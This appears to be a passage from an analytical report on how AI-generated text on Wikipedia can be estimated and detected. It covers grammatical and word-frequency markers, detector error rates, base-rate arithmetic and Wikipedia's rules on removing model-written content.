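Rudnicka told Science in Poland, in the interview *We are not able to reliably identify texts generated by AI*, that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote differently from the current ChatGPT 5.5 and that new versions did not keep the styles of earlier ones. The newest OpenAI model in the paper is GPT-5.4 Mini, so the paper's figures do not cover GPT-5.5.

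El Attar and colleagues tested a later model, GPT-5.6-sol. They trained their classifier on text from all 30 older models and applied it to four new kinds of text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol produced these by continuing the same human-written texts.

| Source | GPT-4 | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| News stories | 98% | 99% |
| Film reviews | 90% | 82% |
| Medical abstracts | 88% | 81% |
| Dialogues | 49% | 44% |
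| All four together | 83% | 78% |

These are macro F1 scores. The newer model was harder to detect in three of the four sources, though the loss was modest.

Much of the grammar the classifier had learned from older models did not help here. Removing the 58 inflection features raised the score for both models together from 81% to 84%, and removing the 47 parse-tree features raised it to 82%. Among the grammatical groups, only the part-of-speech features, which include auxiliary and noun rates, helped. Removing them lowered the score by about one point. A classifier using only the three measures of vocabulary variety scored 89%.

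One of the three measures of vocabulary variety counts the words in a text that appear nowhere else in the collection, so its value depends on the collection's size. An editor with a single article would have to choose a collection to compare it with. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also used a more varied vocabulary than human scientists in the abstracts, but many earlier studies found less variety in model text. El Attar and colleagues caution that their benchmark does not include the newest models.

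### Grokipedia as a field test

Grokipedia allows a test outside the laboratory, on encyclopedia text from xAI's Grok, a model that none of the experiments above included. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) took the 20,000 most-edited articles on English Wikipedia and compared the 17,790 that had a usable Grokipedia counterpart with that counterpart on length, references, vocabulary, readability and similarity of meaning. The paper also calculated the shares of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but combined them with other measures into one score for similarity of style, which averaged 0.88 out of 1. It did not count auxiliaries or passives.

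The readability result comes closest to the markers. Grokipedia's articles had an average Flesch–Kincaid grade of 14.5, compared with 10.7 for Wikipedia's. The grade estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A gap of 3.9 grades could come from sentences about ten words longer, about a third of a syllable more per word, or a mixture of the two. A noun-heavy style would raise the grade because nominalizations are long words, but long sentences with ordinary vocabulary would also raise it. The researchers also extracted the text differently for the two sites and kept Wikipedia's bulleted lists, which can distort sentence length.

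Copying is a larger obstacle. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) collected nearly all of Grokipedia within days of its launch in October 2025 and found that 56% of the entries carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. Other entries copied Wikipedia without the notice. For example, the page on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's opening word for word, including the error "Commissioned on 1996".

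Copied pages make the model's style look closer to Wikipedia's than it is. If half of the Grokipedia pages in the comparison had Wikipedia's average grade of 10.7, the other half would need to average about 18.4 to produce the overall figure of 14.5. The gap on rewritten pages would then be 7.7 grades, twice the measured gap. Copying half the pages would also halve the measured gap in auxiliaries or passives. Grokipedia's grades varied more from page to page than Wikipedia's (a standard deviation of 3.9 against 1.7), although model text usually varies less. Copying explains this too, because a mixture of copies and rewrites has a wide spread even if the rewrites are uniform.

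The copying is uneven within pages, too. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that the two encyclopedias were most similar in meaning in their introductions and less similar further down the page. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* reported that the difference in repetitiveness was greatest in the early sentences. Both findings can be true if Grok reworded the introductions but kept their facts.

A better field test would use Wikipedia versions from before ChatGPT, because both studies used versions from autumn 2025, which may contain model-written text. A researcher could discard every passage that Grokipedia copied verbatim and sort the rest into revisions and generated articles. Pages with a Wikipedia notice have a public log of Grok's edits, so each revised sentence could be paired with its original. Pages without the notice and with low similarity to Wikipedia could be treated as generated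 articles. Counting auxiliaries, passives and participial clauses in each group would show whether the markers also appear in Grok's writing.

### Which markers carry over

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. "Tuned" means instruction-tuned, and "stable" means the direction stayed the same across the tuned families tested.

| Marker | Families tested | Direction in model text | Stable? |
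|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliaries, including "is" | Tuned GPT, Gemini, Llama, Qwen; base LLaMa, Falcon, Mistral | Lower in tuned models, higher in base models | Yes up to 2024; the gap may be narrowing in newer models |
| Passives | Tuned GPT, Gemini, Llama; base Llama | Lower in tuned models, near human in base Llama | Yes, but unclear for Qwen |
| Participial clauses | Tuned GPT and Llama; base Llama | Two to five times the human rate in tuned models, near human in base Llama | Yes in direction, no in size |
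| Nominalizations | Tuned GPT and Llama; base Llama | Higher in tuned models, slightly lower in base Llama | Yes, but probably weaker in models from 2026 |
| All nouns | Tuned GPT, Gemini, Llama, Qwen | Higher in abstracts, slightly lower for Llama in mixed genres | No |
| Clauses joined with "and" | GPT-4o, Llama 3 | Lower in GPT-4o, higher in Llama | No |
| Average sentence length | GPT, Llama, Mistral, MPT, Cohere, Qwen | Varies with model, date and settings | No |
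| Tree depth | GPT, Llama, Mistral, MPT, Cohere, Qwen | Lower in GPT and Qwen, higher in tuned Llama, Mistral and MPT | Only within a family |
| Spread of sentence length and depth | GPT, Llama, Qwen | Narrower than in human text | Yes |
| Vocabulary variety | 30 models in seven families, plus Qwen | Higher or lower, depending on the model | Useful to a classifier, but with no fixed direction |

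## Estimating how much of an encyclopedia models have written

A researcher can estimate how much of an encyclopedia models have written without deciding who wrote any particular article. If people use a word 400 times per million words and a model uses it 600 times, a 500-word article will probably not contain the word, so it is no help in judging that article. But 40,000 such articles written by people should contain it about 8,000 times, and a shift of a few percent in that total is measurable.

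*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study of 490,000 English web pages, counted 27 words and phrases that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "testament". On pages published after ChatGPT's release, the combined rate of these terms rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. The rise is good evidence that models have changed the web, but estimating the share of text they wrote also requires knowing how much a model changes the frequency of each word.

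### From word frequencies to a share

Huang and colleagues measured those changes by having GPT-4o-mini revise Featured Articles. Their estimator assumes that a share η (eta) of the text has been through a model and that the rest is as people would have written it. Let f* be a word's expected frequency without models, and r the relative change that a model causes, so that r = 0.5 for a word the model uses 50% more often. The observed frequency f is then a mixture:

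f = (1 − η) × f* + η × f* × (1 + r) = f* + η × f* × r

The word's shift, f − f*, is therefore the share η of the shift that would occur if a model had revised everything, f* × r. One word would be enough to solve for η if frequencies never moved by chance. Because they do, each word gives a slightly different answer, and Huang and colleagues take the value of η that fits all the words best by least squares:

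η = Σ (f − f*) × f* × r / Σ (f* × r)²

Σ means adding up over all the chosen words. Here is the calculation with two invented words, in occurrences per million:

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected frequency without models | 400 | 1,000 |
| Effect of a model | +50% | −30% |
| Shift if a model had revised everything | +200 | −300 |
| Observed frequency | 404 | 994 |
| Actual shift | +4 | −6 |

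η = (4 × 200 + 6 × 300) / (200² + 300²) = 2,600 / 130,000 = 2%

If word A had instead occurred 410 times per million, perhaps because of a news event, it would by itself imply a share of 5%. The combined estimate would rise only to 2.9%, because word B has the larger expected shift and therefore gets more weight.

Two words are still far too few. In 20 million words (40,000 articles of 500 words each), the 2% estimate would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points from chance alone. With 50 words like A and 50 like B, the standard error falls to about 0.25 points. Both figures assume that words occur independently, which they don't, so the real errors are larger.

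The same formula would work with a grammatical marker, such as the rate of auxiliary verbs, in place of a word's frequency. Words are more practical because there are so many of them that unrelated changes in their frequencies partly cancel out. They also reveal light editing that grammatical markers miss. Shan and colleagues found "notably" 27 times as often in model-edited text as in human text and "consequently" 21 times as often, but none of their 14 stylometric features captured either word.

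### Choosing the words

A useful word is common enough to count reliably, and the model must change its frequency a lot. Huang and colleagues considered only the 10,000 most common words in Google's collection of digitised books, to keep out terms tied to one subject, and then set two thresholds. The first is a minimum frequency, from once in 500 words to once in 20,000. The second concerns the quantity (r + 1) / r², which gets smaller as the model's effect gets larger. This formula treats a change and its exact reversal as equally large. With the threshold set at 0.45, a word qualifies if the model raises its frequency by at least 45% or lowers it by at least 31%, since 1 / 1.45 is 0.69. (The inequality in the paper appears to be printed backwards, and would keep the words that the model barely changes.)

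One pair of thresholds, once in 5,500 words and 0.45, leaves 115 words. Editors might suspect some of them, such as "significant", "despite", "primarily" and "serving", but most are plain, including "had", "can", "but", "very" and "out". "Crucial" and "additionally", which the researchers also found rising on Wikipedia, are not among them.

Some words on the list are also weak markers of AI writing because their frequencies depend on an article's subject. "Players", "fought", "struck" and "victory" will become more or less common if Wikipedia's coverage of sport or war changes, whether or not models do the writing. The effects also come only from the openings of Featured Articles, which may not represent other pages. Huang and colleagues tried both a single list for all eight subject categories and a separate list for each, based on the words common in that category.

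### Removing the earlier trend

Word frequencies were drifting before chatbots existed. Huang and colleagues calculated the expected frequency f* by averaging the 2018, 2019 and 2020 versions of the pages. They then ran the estimator on every year from 2018 to 2022, when the true share should have been close to zero, and fitted a straight line to the results. They used that line to estimate ordinary drift for 2023 to 2025 and subtracted it from their results for those years.

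Suppose the estimates for 2018 to 2022 are −0.1%, 0%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. The line reaches 0.6% in 2025, and subtracting that from a raw estimate of 2% for the same year gives 1.4%. The correction is sensitive to each of the five points. If the 2022 estimate were 0.5% instead, the line would reach 0.84% and the corrected share would be about 1.2%.

The researchers also used the early years to choose the thresholds. They ranked 800 pairs by how closely the early estimates followed a line and, separately, by how flat that line was, then kept the pairs in the top 250 of both rankings. These criteria conflict because R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of variation that the line explains, and a perfectly flat line explains none. For the full texts, only 18 pairs met both criteria, whereas about 78 would be expected if the rankings were unrelated. A simpler rule, such as keeping the pairs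 whose estimates for 2018 to 2022 stayed closest to zero, would be easier to defend.

### About 1%

With these choices, Huang and colleagues estimate the influence of language models at about 1% in certain categories and higher in some. They stress that the results depend on which words and texts are used. Their last snapshot is from 1 January 2025, so the estimate covers just over two years of chatbot use.

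A figure of 1% means that word frequencies moved as far as they would if GPT-4o-mini had revised 1% of the text. It does not mean that models wrote 1% of the articles. If editors used models for lighter changes with half the effect on each word's frequency, models would have to change 2% of the text to produce the same 1% figure.

The estimate also depends on the model. In the essays that Rudnicka and Juzek studied, models from 2026 preferred different common words than models from 2024 did. If later models shift the chosen words by only half as much as GPT-4o-mini did, the estimate will be half the true share. Anyone applying the method to snapshots from 2026 should measure these shifts again with current models.

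### Grammar on real pages

If models have influenced about 1% of the text, their effect on Wikipedia's average grammar should be almost invisible. In the earlier invented example, auxiliaries made up 9% of the words in human articles and 7.5% in model articles. Replacing 1% of the human text with model text would lower the rate from 9% to 8.985%. Halving the number of passives in 1% of the text would lower a rate of 16 per 1,000 words to 15.92.

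Huang and colleagues nevertheless measured these rates on the real pages and compared the trends with the effects of revision. They summarise the trends after 2023 in a table and describe those from 2020 to 2025 in an appendix.

| Measure | Effect of model revision | Real pages after 2023 | Real pages, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliaries | Falls | Falls | Marginal decline |
| Forms of "to be" | Falls | Falls | Marginal decline |
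| Passives | Falls | Rises | Unlike the effect of revision |
| Nouns | Rises slightly | Rises | Stable |
| Pronouns | Falls | Flat | Stable |
| Prepositions | Flat | Rises | Steady rise |
| Conjunctions | Flat | Rises | Stable |
| Average sentence length | Rises | Rises | Notable rise |
| Parse-tree depth | Rises, mainly in Simple English | Rises | Steady rise |
| Clause rate | Rises, mainly in Simple English | Rises | Steady rise |
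| Sentences opening with a pronoun | Falls | Rises | Stable |
| Sentences opening with an article | Flat or falls | Rises | Rise |

The researchers did not count participial clauses or nominalizations. Counting both in the same yearly snapshots would be a natural next step.

The summary table has 23 measures, including word length, vocabulary variety and six readability formulas. The real pages and the simulation move in the same direction on 14 of them and in opposite directions on three (passives, pronoun openings and the Dale–Chall readability score). On the other six, one of the two is flat. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changes are largely consistent with how models tend to write.

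The appendix supports a weaker conclusion. It describes nouns, conjunctions and sentences that open with pronouns as stable on real pages, and seems to say the same of two syllable counts. It also disagrees with the table on whether models avoid opening sentences with articles. Going by the appendix, real pages and model text agree on 12 measures, including one on which neither changes, and conflict on three. On the other eight, only one of them changes.

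The 14 agreements are weaker evidence than they appear, because many of the measures overlap. If the 17 measures that move on both sides were independent and each had an even chance of agreeing, 14 or more would agree less than 1% of the time. But two of the 14 are auxiliaries and "to be", three describe word length, four describe sentence length or complexity, and three are readability formulas calculated largely from word and sentence length. The other two are vocabulary variety and nouns. That makes perhaps five separate agreements, and the one on nouns is in doubt.

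### Trends that began before chatbots

Models cannot be the main cause of several of the agreements, because these started too early. Tree depth and clause rate rose steadily every year from 2020 to 2025. The snapshots date from 1 January, so three of those five yearly increases had happened by 1 January 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release. Sentence length also rose notably over the period. If models lengthened the average sentence from 20 words to 24, a 1% share of model writing would add 0.04 words to Wikipedia's average.

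Therefore, either human editors must have caused most of the rise or the true share is many times larger than 1%. The increase in passives is evidence against a much larger share, since heavy model use should have made them less common. The reasons for the human trend are unknown. Editors may have merged short sentences as articles matured, or newer articles may cover subjects that need longer sentences.

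The cause of the decline in auxiliary verbs is harder to determine. The decline is small and in the direction models would produce, but an effect of 0.015 points would be too small to see on a chart. The safest reading is that people were already using slightly fewer auxiliaries and models may have added a little to the decline.

The Flesch–Kincaid grade fell at first and then rose. Huang and colleagues describe readability on real pages as varying only slightly, and they see no influence of models on it so far.

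The researchers subtracted the earlier trend from their word-based estimates but not from the grammatical measures. Subtracting it from both would make the comparison fairer. If sentences grew by 0.2 words a year up to 2022 and by 0.3 words a year afterwards, only the extra 0.1 would need a new explanation. The test would work better with snapshots back to 2018, which the researchers already have.

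### Counting flagged articles

The other way to estimate a share is to run a detector on every article, count the flags and correct for the detector's errors. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, did this for 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They used GPTZero, a commercial detector, and Binoculars, a free one that compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. They set each detector's cutoff to flag about 1% of a baseline of 2,965 articles written before March 2022.

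GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36%, and Binoculars flagged 96. The researchers subtracted a 1% false positive rate from GPTZero's figure to get their estimate of 4.36%. GPTZero also flagged 39 of the older baseline articles, or 1.3%, and subtracting that rate instead would give a slightly lower estimate of about 4.0%.

The overlap between the detectors is the best evidence that the flags are meaningful. Both flagged the same 45 new articles, while two unrelated detectors with these flag rates would have had about five in common. No older article was flagged by both.

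Subtraction corrects for false positives only. A detector also misses some model text, and a full correction needs its sensitivity s, the share of model-written articles that it catches. If e is the false positive rate and π the true share, then:

share flagged = s × π + e × (1 − π), so π = (share flagged − e) / (s − e)

The detector flagged 5.36% of articles. With a false positive rate, e, of 1%, the share written by models would be 4.4% if the detector caught all of them, 5.5% if it caught 80%, and 8.9% if it caught half. Brooks and colleagues did not estimate the detector's sensitivity because they would have had to guess how editors use models. They call their figure a lower bound.

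Brooks and colleagues may well have missed a large share of AI-written articles. They relied on Binoculars, one of the zero-shot detectors that did little better than chance in *WETBench*, as Bayer and Mitchsavl point out in *To wiki, perchance to groki*, a research column in Wikipedia's community newspaper. However, Brooks and colleagues were looking for articles with substantial model text, and whole articles pasted from a chatbot are easier to detect than edits.

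The researchers read the page histories of the 45 articles that both detectors flagged. Eight promoted a business or other organisation, including a UK estate that was for sale at the time. Another eight pushed a political viewpoint, and one user wrote five of those, about Albanian conflicts. In three cases the editors had said they were translating. Others, about snakes, fungi or Indian food, came from knowledgeable people who seemed to use a model as a writing tool. Volunteers soon deleted some of these pages, so model text makes up a larger share of new articles than of surviving ones.

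Translation also complicated the estimates in other languages. The share of new articles flagged was lower in German, French and Italian than in English. In Italian, Binoculars flagged 57 articles that one editor had translated from French.

Brooks and colleagues' estimate of 4% and Huang and colleagues' estimate of 1% can both be right, because new articles are a small part of the encyclopedia. For example, if one article in ten dates from after ChatGPT's release and models wrote 5% of those, they wrote 0.5% of all articles. The rest of the 1% could come from edits to older pages. Bestvater and colleagues found a similar gap on the wider web. In July 2026 their detector flagged 10% of English pages, but over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release.

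### Estimates from 2026

More recent figures for Wikipedia come from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university students write articles as coursework. Davis's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) covers all 3,078 new articles that participants in Wiki Education's programmes had created since 2022. Pangram, another commercial detector, flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) also gives the share of what students added each university term that the detector Pangram flagged as AI-written. The share was near zero until ChatGPT's launch and peaked in spring 2025. It fell to just above 10% after the organisation began warning students and emailing those whose text was flagged. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises outside the public encyclopedia. Students are also not typical editors, and the organisation has no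 good way to measure how much AI-written text Pangram misses.

The most careful correction for detector errors comes from a study of the web as a whole. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and August 2026 with an open version of Pangram, and also scored the English pages with Binoculars. They estimated false positives from pages collected before 2022, when almost nothing was model-written, and sensitivity from texts of known origin. They let both rates vary by language, and the false positive rate also by text length and type of website. In their tests Binoculars caught only 15% of model text in languages other than English, which is a reason to distrust the low figures of Brooks and colleagues for German, French and Italian.

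In August 2026, an estimated 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The estimate was 11.6% for the few hundred most heavily linked websites, which include those of Wikimedia (the organisation behind Wikipedia), WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. This average is a poor guide to Wikipedia because its volunteers delete model-written text and most of its pages are older than chatbots.

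Bestvater and colleagues used the same open detector and put the share at 10% of English pages, less than half of Visokay and colleagues' 24%. Bestvater's team counted pages with significant signs of AI authorship and reported the raw share. Visokay's team also counted pages that a model had only edited, and they adjusted their estimate for pages the detectors missed. Two estimates of Wikipedia's AI-written share could differ as widely for the same reasons.

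Wikipedia is well suited to the kind of correction Visokay and colleagues made, because its page histories contain many human-written articles from before 2022. Researchers could use these articles to estimate the false positive rate for each subject, and model revisions of those articles to estimate sensitivity. Running the word-based estimator on the same pages would show whether the two methods agree.

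## Judging who wrote a single article

An editor with one flagged article cannot correct for a classifier's false positives the way researchers can when they estimate how much of an encyclopedia models have written. The flag makes it more likely that a model wrote the article, but the probability also depends on how common model-written articles are.

### What a flag is worth

Reinhart and colleagues' random forest wrongly flagged 9.8% of human texts as model-written and missed 4.2% of model texts. The table applies those rates to 10,000 articles. It is plausible that models wrote 5% of new articles and 1% of the whole encyclopedia.

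| | 5% model-written | 1% model-written | 50% model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model articles flagged | 479 of 500 | 96 of 100 | 4,790 of 5,000 |
| Human articles flagged | 931 of 9,500 | 970 of 9,900 | 490 of 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 34% | 9% | 91% |

In all three columns, the classifier flags 95.8% of model-written articles and 9.8% of human-written ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a model wrote the article by 95.8 / 9.8, or about 9.8. If 5% of articles are model-written, the odds are 1 to 19 before the flag and 9.8 to 19 after it, a probability of 34%. For 95% of flags to be right at that share, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one human article in 375.

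These error rates come from genres other than encyclopedia articles. On Wikipedia text, the boosted-tree classifiers of Przystalski and colleagues wrongly flagged 10% or 2% of human texts, depending on the features. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of human texts and catches 95.8% of model texts, 72% of the articles it flags are model-written when models wrote 5% of all articles, and 33% when they wrote 1%. The classifier would catch fewer texts by a model whose writing was not in its training data.

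The reliability of a human judge's tags also depends on how many of the pages are model-written. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of chatbots judged articles correctly about 90% of the time, and concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. If the expert is right about 90% of each kind of page, that is true when half of the pages are model-written. When only 5% are, about seven of every ten tags are wrong. But editors usually check pages where something already seems odd, and the share of model-written pages among those is probably well above 5%.

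### Human drafts that a model polished

The calculation also assumes that every article was written entirely by a human or entirely by a model. Many are a mix of both, for example when an editor writes a draft and asks a chatbot to improve it.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* measured how much revision by a model changes the grammar of student essays. When asked for a general revision, the three models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and determiners by 25% to 50%, and they used 57% to 90% more adjectives. When the students revised their own drafts, the rate of each word class usually changed by less than 5%. Asking the models for minimal edits reduced these changes only slightly. Pronouns still fell by 31% to 56%, and adjectives rose by 40% to 87%. The shift may be smaller in encyclopedia articles, which have fewer pronouns to lose.

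People can also use a chatbot without such a clear effect on the text. In a separate trial, 55 participants could use one while writing about whether money leads to happiness. The 28 who generated less than 40% of their text with it wrote essays similar in content to those of people who had no chatbot.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* covers polishing in a more formal genre. The researchers asked colleagues and students which prompts they used to improve their writing, then had GPT-3.5 apply ten of them to 3,000 passages from papers published in 2022. The polished passages had more adverbial clauses, negations and commas than the originals, and fewer conjunctions, compounds and brackets. In the essays, by contrast, the models used 13% to 90% more coordinating conjunctions such as "and". The models and genres differ, and the definitions of a conjunction may too, so conjunctions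 are a poor guide to whether a model has edited a text.

The researchers also tried to use 24 such features to separate paragraphs of real papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. The AUC was only 0.65, partly because people presumably still wrote many of the later paragraphs without AI help.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. In one experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polished 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all written before ChatGPT's release. The meaning changed little, but the variance of a score for writing complexity typically fell by 21% to 50%. There were exceptions, such as a 23% rise when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

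As with sentence length, a narrower spread of scores helps little in judging a single text. If polishing halved the variance of the score without changing its average, and the scores were normally distributed, the best possible rule based on the score would sort only 58% of texts correctly.

Polishing also weakened traces of the individual writer. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict traits such as age group, personality and political affiliation from people's original writing. On the polished versions, the programs' F1 scores were about 6 points lower on average, though still above chance.

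### Model drafts that a person edited

Editing in the other direction removes markers. Suppose an editor takes the invented chatbot passage about Hollin Bridge from the start of this report and deletes the "-ing" phrase at the end of each sentence:

> Hollin Bridge is a stone bridge over the River Wenn in northern England. Its completion in 1890 and subsequent widening in 1934 strengthened regional transportation. Flood damage to one pier prompted a restoration in 1968.

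The passage now has no participial clauses, and its sentences average 11.7 words, close to the human version's 11.5. It still has no passives, only one auxiliary in 35 words, and four nominalizations. A model wrote every word, but a few seconds of editing removed the marker that best separates chatbot writing from human writing.

Volunteers who tidy Wikipedia may remove evidence of AI writing without meaning to. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing asks readers not to treat the signs themselves as the problem, because cleaning up the style can hide invented facts or sources. It adds that some writers may change their style to avoid accusations.

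### Articles with several authors

When several people and a model have worked on an article, the human text dilutes the model's grammatical markers. Suppose a 1,000-word article contains 250 words by GPT-4o. Reinhart and colleagues found that people use 1.7 participial clauses per 1,000 words and GPT-4o uses about 9. At these rates, the article should have about 3.5, compared with 1.7 if people had written all of it.

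If such clauses occur independently, flagging articles with four or more would catch just under half of these mixed articles and wrongly flag 9% of human ones. Counting only in the 250-word passage works better. Flagging passages with two or more such clauses would catch about two-thirds of GPT-4o's passages and wrongly flag 7% of human ones.

The gain disappears if the editor doesn't know which passage to test. In an article made up of 20 human-written passages of this length, the chance that at least one fails the test is about three in four. An editor should therefore choose the passage before counting anything in it, based on something else, such as a large recent edit.

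### People who write like models

Much ordinary encyclopedia prose is formulaic. In 2002 a program called rambot began turning US census data into short Wikipedia articles about towns. This was long before language models could write such articles. Rambot's articles repeat the same sentence patterns with different numbers, so a test that measures variety would flag them as possibly written by a language model.

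Wikipedia's house style can also be mistaken for AI writing. According to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*, many volunteers have pointed to em dashes as a sign of AI, although Wikipedia's own style uses them.

False positives are a more serious risk for second-language writers. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025), a review mainly of research from 2023 to 2025, lists high false positive rates for non-native English writers among the main weaknesses of current detectors. The review covers detectors in general, so it does not show that counts of auxiliaries or participial clauses have the same bias. A detector that looks for predictable wording might penalise writers with a small vocabulary, but a test that counts "-ing" clauses might pass writers who avoid complex sentences and so use few of them. Anyone who wants to use grammatical markers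 on Wikipedia should measure the false positive rate separately for second-language editors, using articles they wrote before ChatGPT was released.

Second-language editors also have good reasons to use a model in ways Wikipedia allows, such as correcting grammar or translating an article. Their work could therefore be correctly flagged as model-assisted even though they broke no rule.

Forensic linguists, who testify about authorship in court, can usually compare a text with a known suspect's earlier writing. In the Unabomber case, twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate" and "presumably", linked an anonymous manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writings. US federal courts also consider whether a technique's error rate is known. Nobody has established an error rate for grammatical markers on current Wikipedia articles, with current models and a realistic mix of editors.

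### What Wikipedia's rules allow

Over the past two years, English Wikipedia's editors have made model-written text easier to remove, but they still give little weight to stylistic evidence.

In August 2025 they adopted a rule, known as G15, that lets administrators delete some model-written pages without the usual week of discussion. It covers pages that only a model could plausibly have written and that no person seems to have reviewed. Roth (2025), in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, lists the three signs that administrators look for:

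- text addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "I hope that helps!"
- nonsensical citations, for example with the wrong authors
- references that do not exist

Traits such as promotional language or overuse of "moreover" cannot be the only basis for deletion under this rule. Even the permitted signs are uncommon, and Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes the criteria as technical and seldom applicable.

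The broader restriction followed on 20 March 2026. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, as Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The previous guideline only barred editors from generating new articles from scratch. The new one also bars them from using models to rewrite existing text, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest changes to their own writing, if a person reviews the changes and the model adds no content, and they may translate articles from other language editions under separate rules.

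The first version allowed "refinements" to an editor's own writing. A week later, Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a narrower wording, "basic copyedits". The information page defines these as corrections to spelling, punctuation, capitalization and formatting, plus small local changes such as splitting an overlong sentence. Anything that needs fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting. The models that removed a third or more of the pronouns from student essays when asked for minimal edits would have exceeded this limit, so an editor who asks a model for only minimal edits could still break the rule.

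Some people write like models, so "more evidence than just stylistic or linguistic signs is needed to justify sanctions", according to Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models. It recommends checking whether the text complies with the core content policies and looking at the editor's recent edits.

That sentence protects people. The standard for removing text is in the information page, which has less authority than a guideline. Editors may act against text without finding a specific error in it if its origin is "certain or reasonably close to certain". A flag that is right 34% of the time falls far short of that. A footnote adds that the origin is very often uncertain, but that many cases are clear, such as when editors say, if asked, that their articles are AI-generated.

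Editors can also remove a person's contributions in bulk, without reviewing each one, under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. Three conditions apply:

1. The person is blocked for AI use, is inactive, has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up, or is the subject of a discussion in which other editors agreed to the removal.
2. If there is a block, the person has had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal is under way.
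3. The contributions match, in timing and pattern, other edits that very probably came from a model.

Grammar could be part of the "pattern" in the third condition, but only after editors have identified other model-written edits by the same person. Anyone can reverse the removal by checking the text and its sources and taking responsibility for them.

### Which evidence to check first

Checking for invented references is the best place to start, because anyone can repeat the check and the result matters whoever wrote the article. Some checks take seconds. A 13-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, is valid only if its digits, multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, add up to a multiple of 10. The total for 978-0-306-40615-7 is 100, so that number is valid. A made-up number passes by chance one time in ten.

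Human editors mistype numbers and web pages disappear, so a single failed reference check in an old article means little. A cited paper that no catalogue lists, in a journal issue that never contained it, is much harder to explain. Suppose 20% of model-written articles and 0.1% of human-written ones contain such a reference (both rates are invented). If models wrote 5% of all articles, finding one raises the probability that a model wrote the article from 5% to 91%. Finding none lowers it only to 4%, so a clean reference list is weak evidence that a human wrote the article.

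The editor should then read the sources that exist and check whether they support the text. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes accuracy as the central question in the organization's 2025 courses, which took place before the current ban. Its staff did not necessarily consider AI use a problem if the content was accurate, since other editors can improve the style. An editor must remove a claim that its source does not support, even if a person wrote it.

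An editor can search the page history for the edit that added a suspicious passage. Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide tells volunteers to do this for any suspected text and to check that it dates from 2023 or later. The volunteers warn that searches for signs of AI turn up older text "startlingly often".

Checking whether a passage predates ChatGPT takes little effort and makes a classifier's flag much more likely to be right. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages are model-written and 9,000 are older than ChatGPT. If the random forest checks all 10,000, 9% of its flags are right. If it checks only the 1,000 newer passages, it flags 96 of the 100 model-written ones and about 88 of the 900 human-written ones, so 52% of its flags are right.

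The original edit may contain evidence that later editors removed, such as Markdown formatting or a remark by the chatbot. In older cases, several people may have corrected false statements in the same passage without realising that a chatbot had written them.

The history also supplies the known writing that forensic linguists rely on. If an editor used 5 passives per 1,000 words in 2019 and uses 5 now, the low rate is a personal habit. A drop from 15 to 5 within a month in 2025 would be more informative, if the editor was still writing about similar subjects. This comparison also protects second-language writers, because it measures them against their own earlier text. New accounts have no earlier text to compare, so the simplest step is to ask the editor.

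Grammar is most useful for deciding which pages to read, and volunteers already use it this way. One search in the AI Cleanup guide finds pages that contain "underscoring" and also have a comma followed by an "-ing" word and "its", a common pattern in model text from 2024 and 2025.

A classifier could do the same job on a larger scale. In the example with 10,000 articles, 5% of them model-written, the random forest flags 1,410 articles, including 479 of the 500 model-written ones. A volunteer who checked the references and history of only the flagged pages would read 14% of the articles and reach 96% of the model-written ones. About 21 of the 8,590 unread articles, or 0.2%, would be model-written. These figures would hold only if the classifier had trained on encyclopedia text and on text from similar models, so volunteers should also check a random sample of unflagged pages to estimate how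 many it misses.
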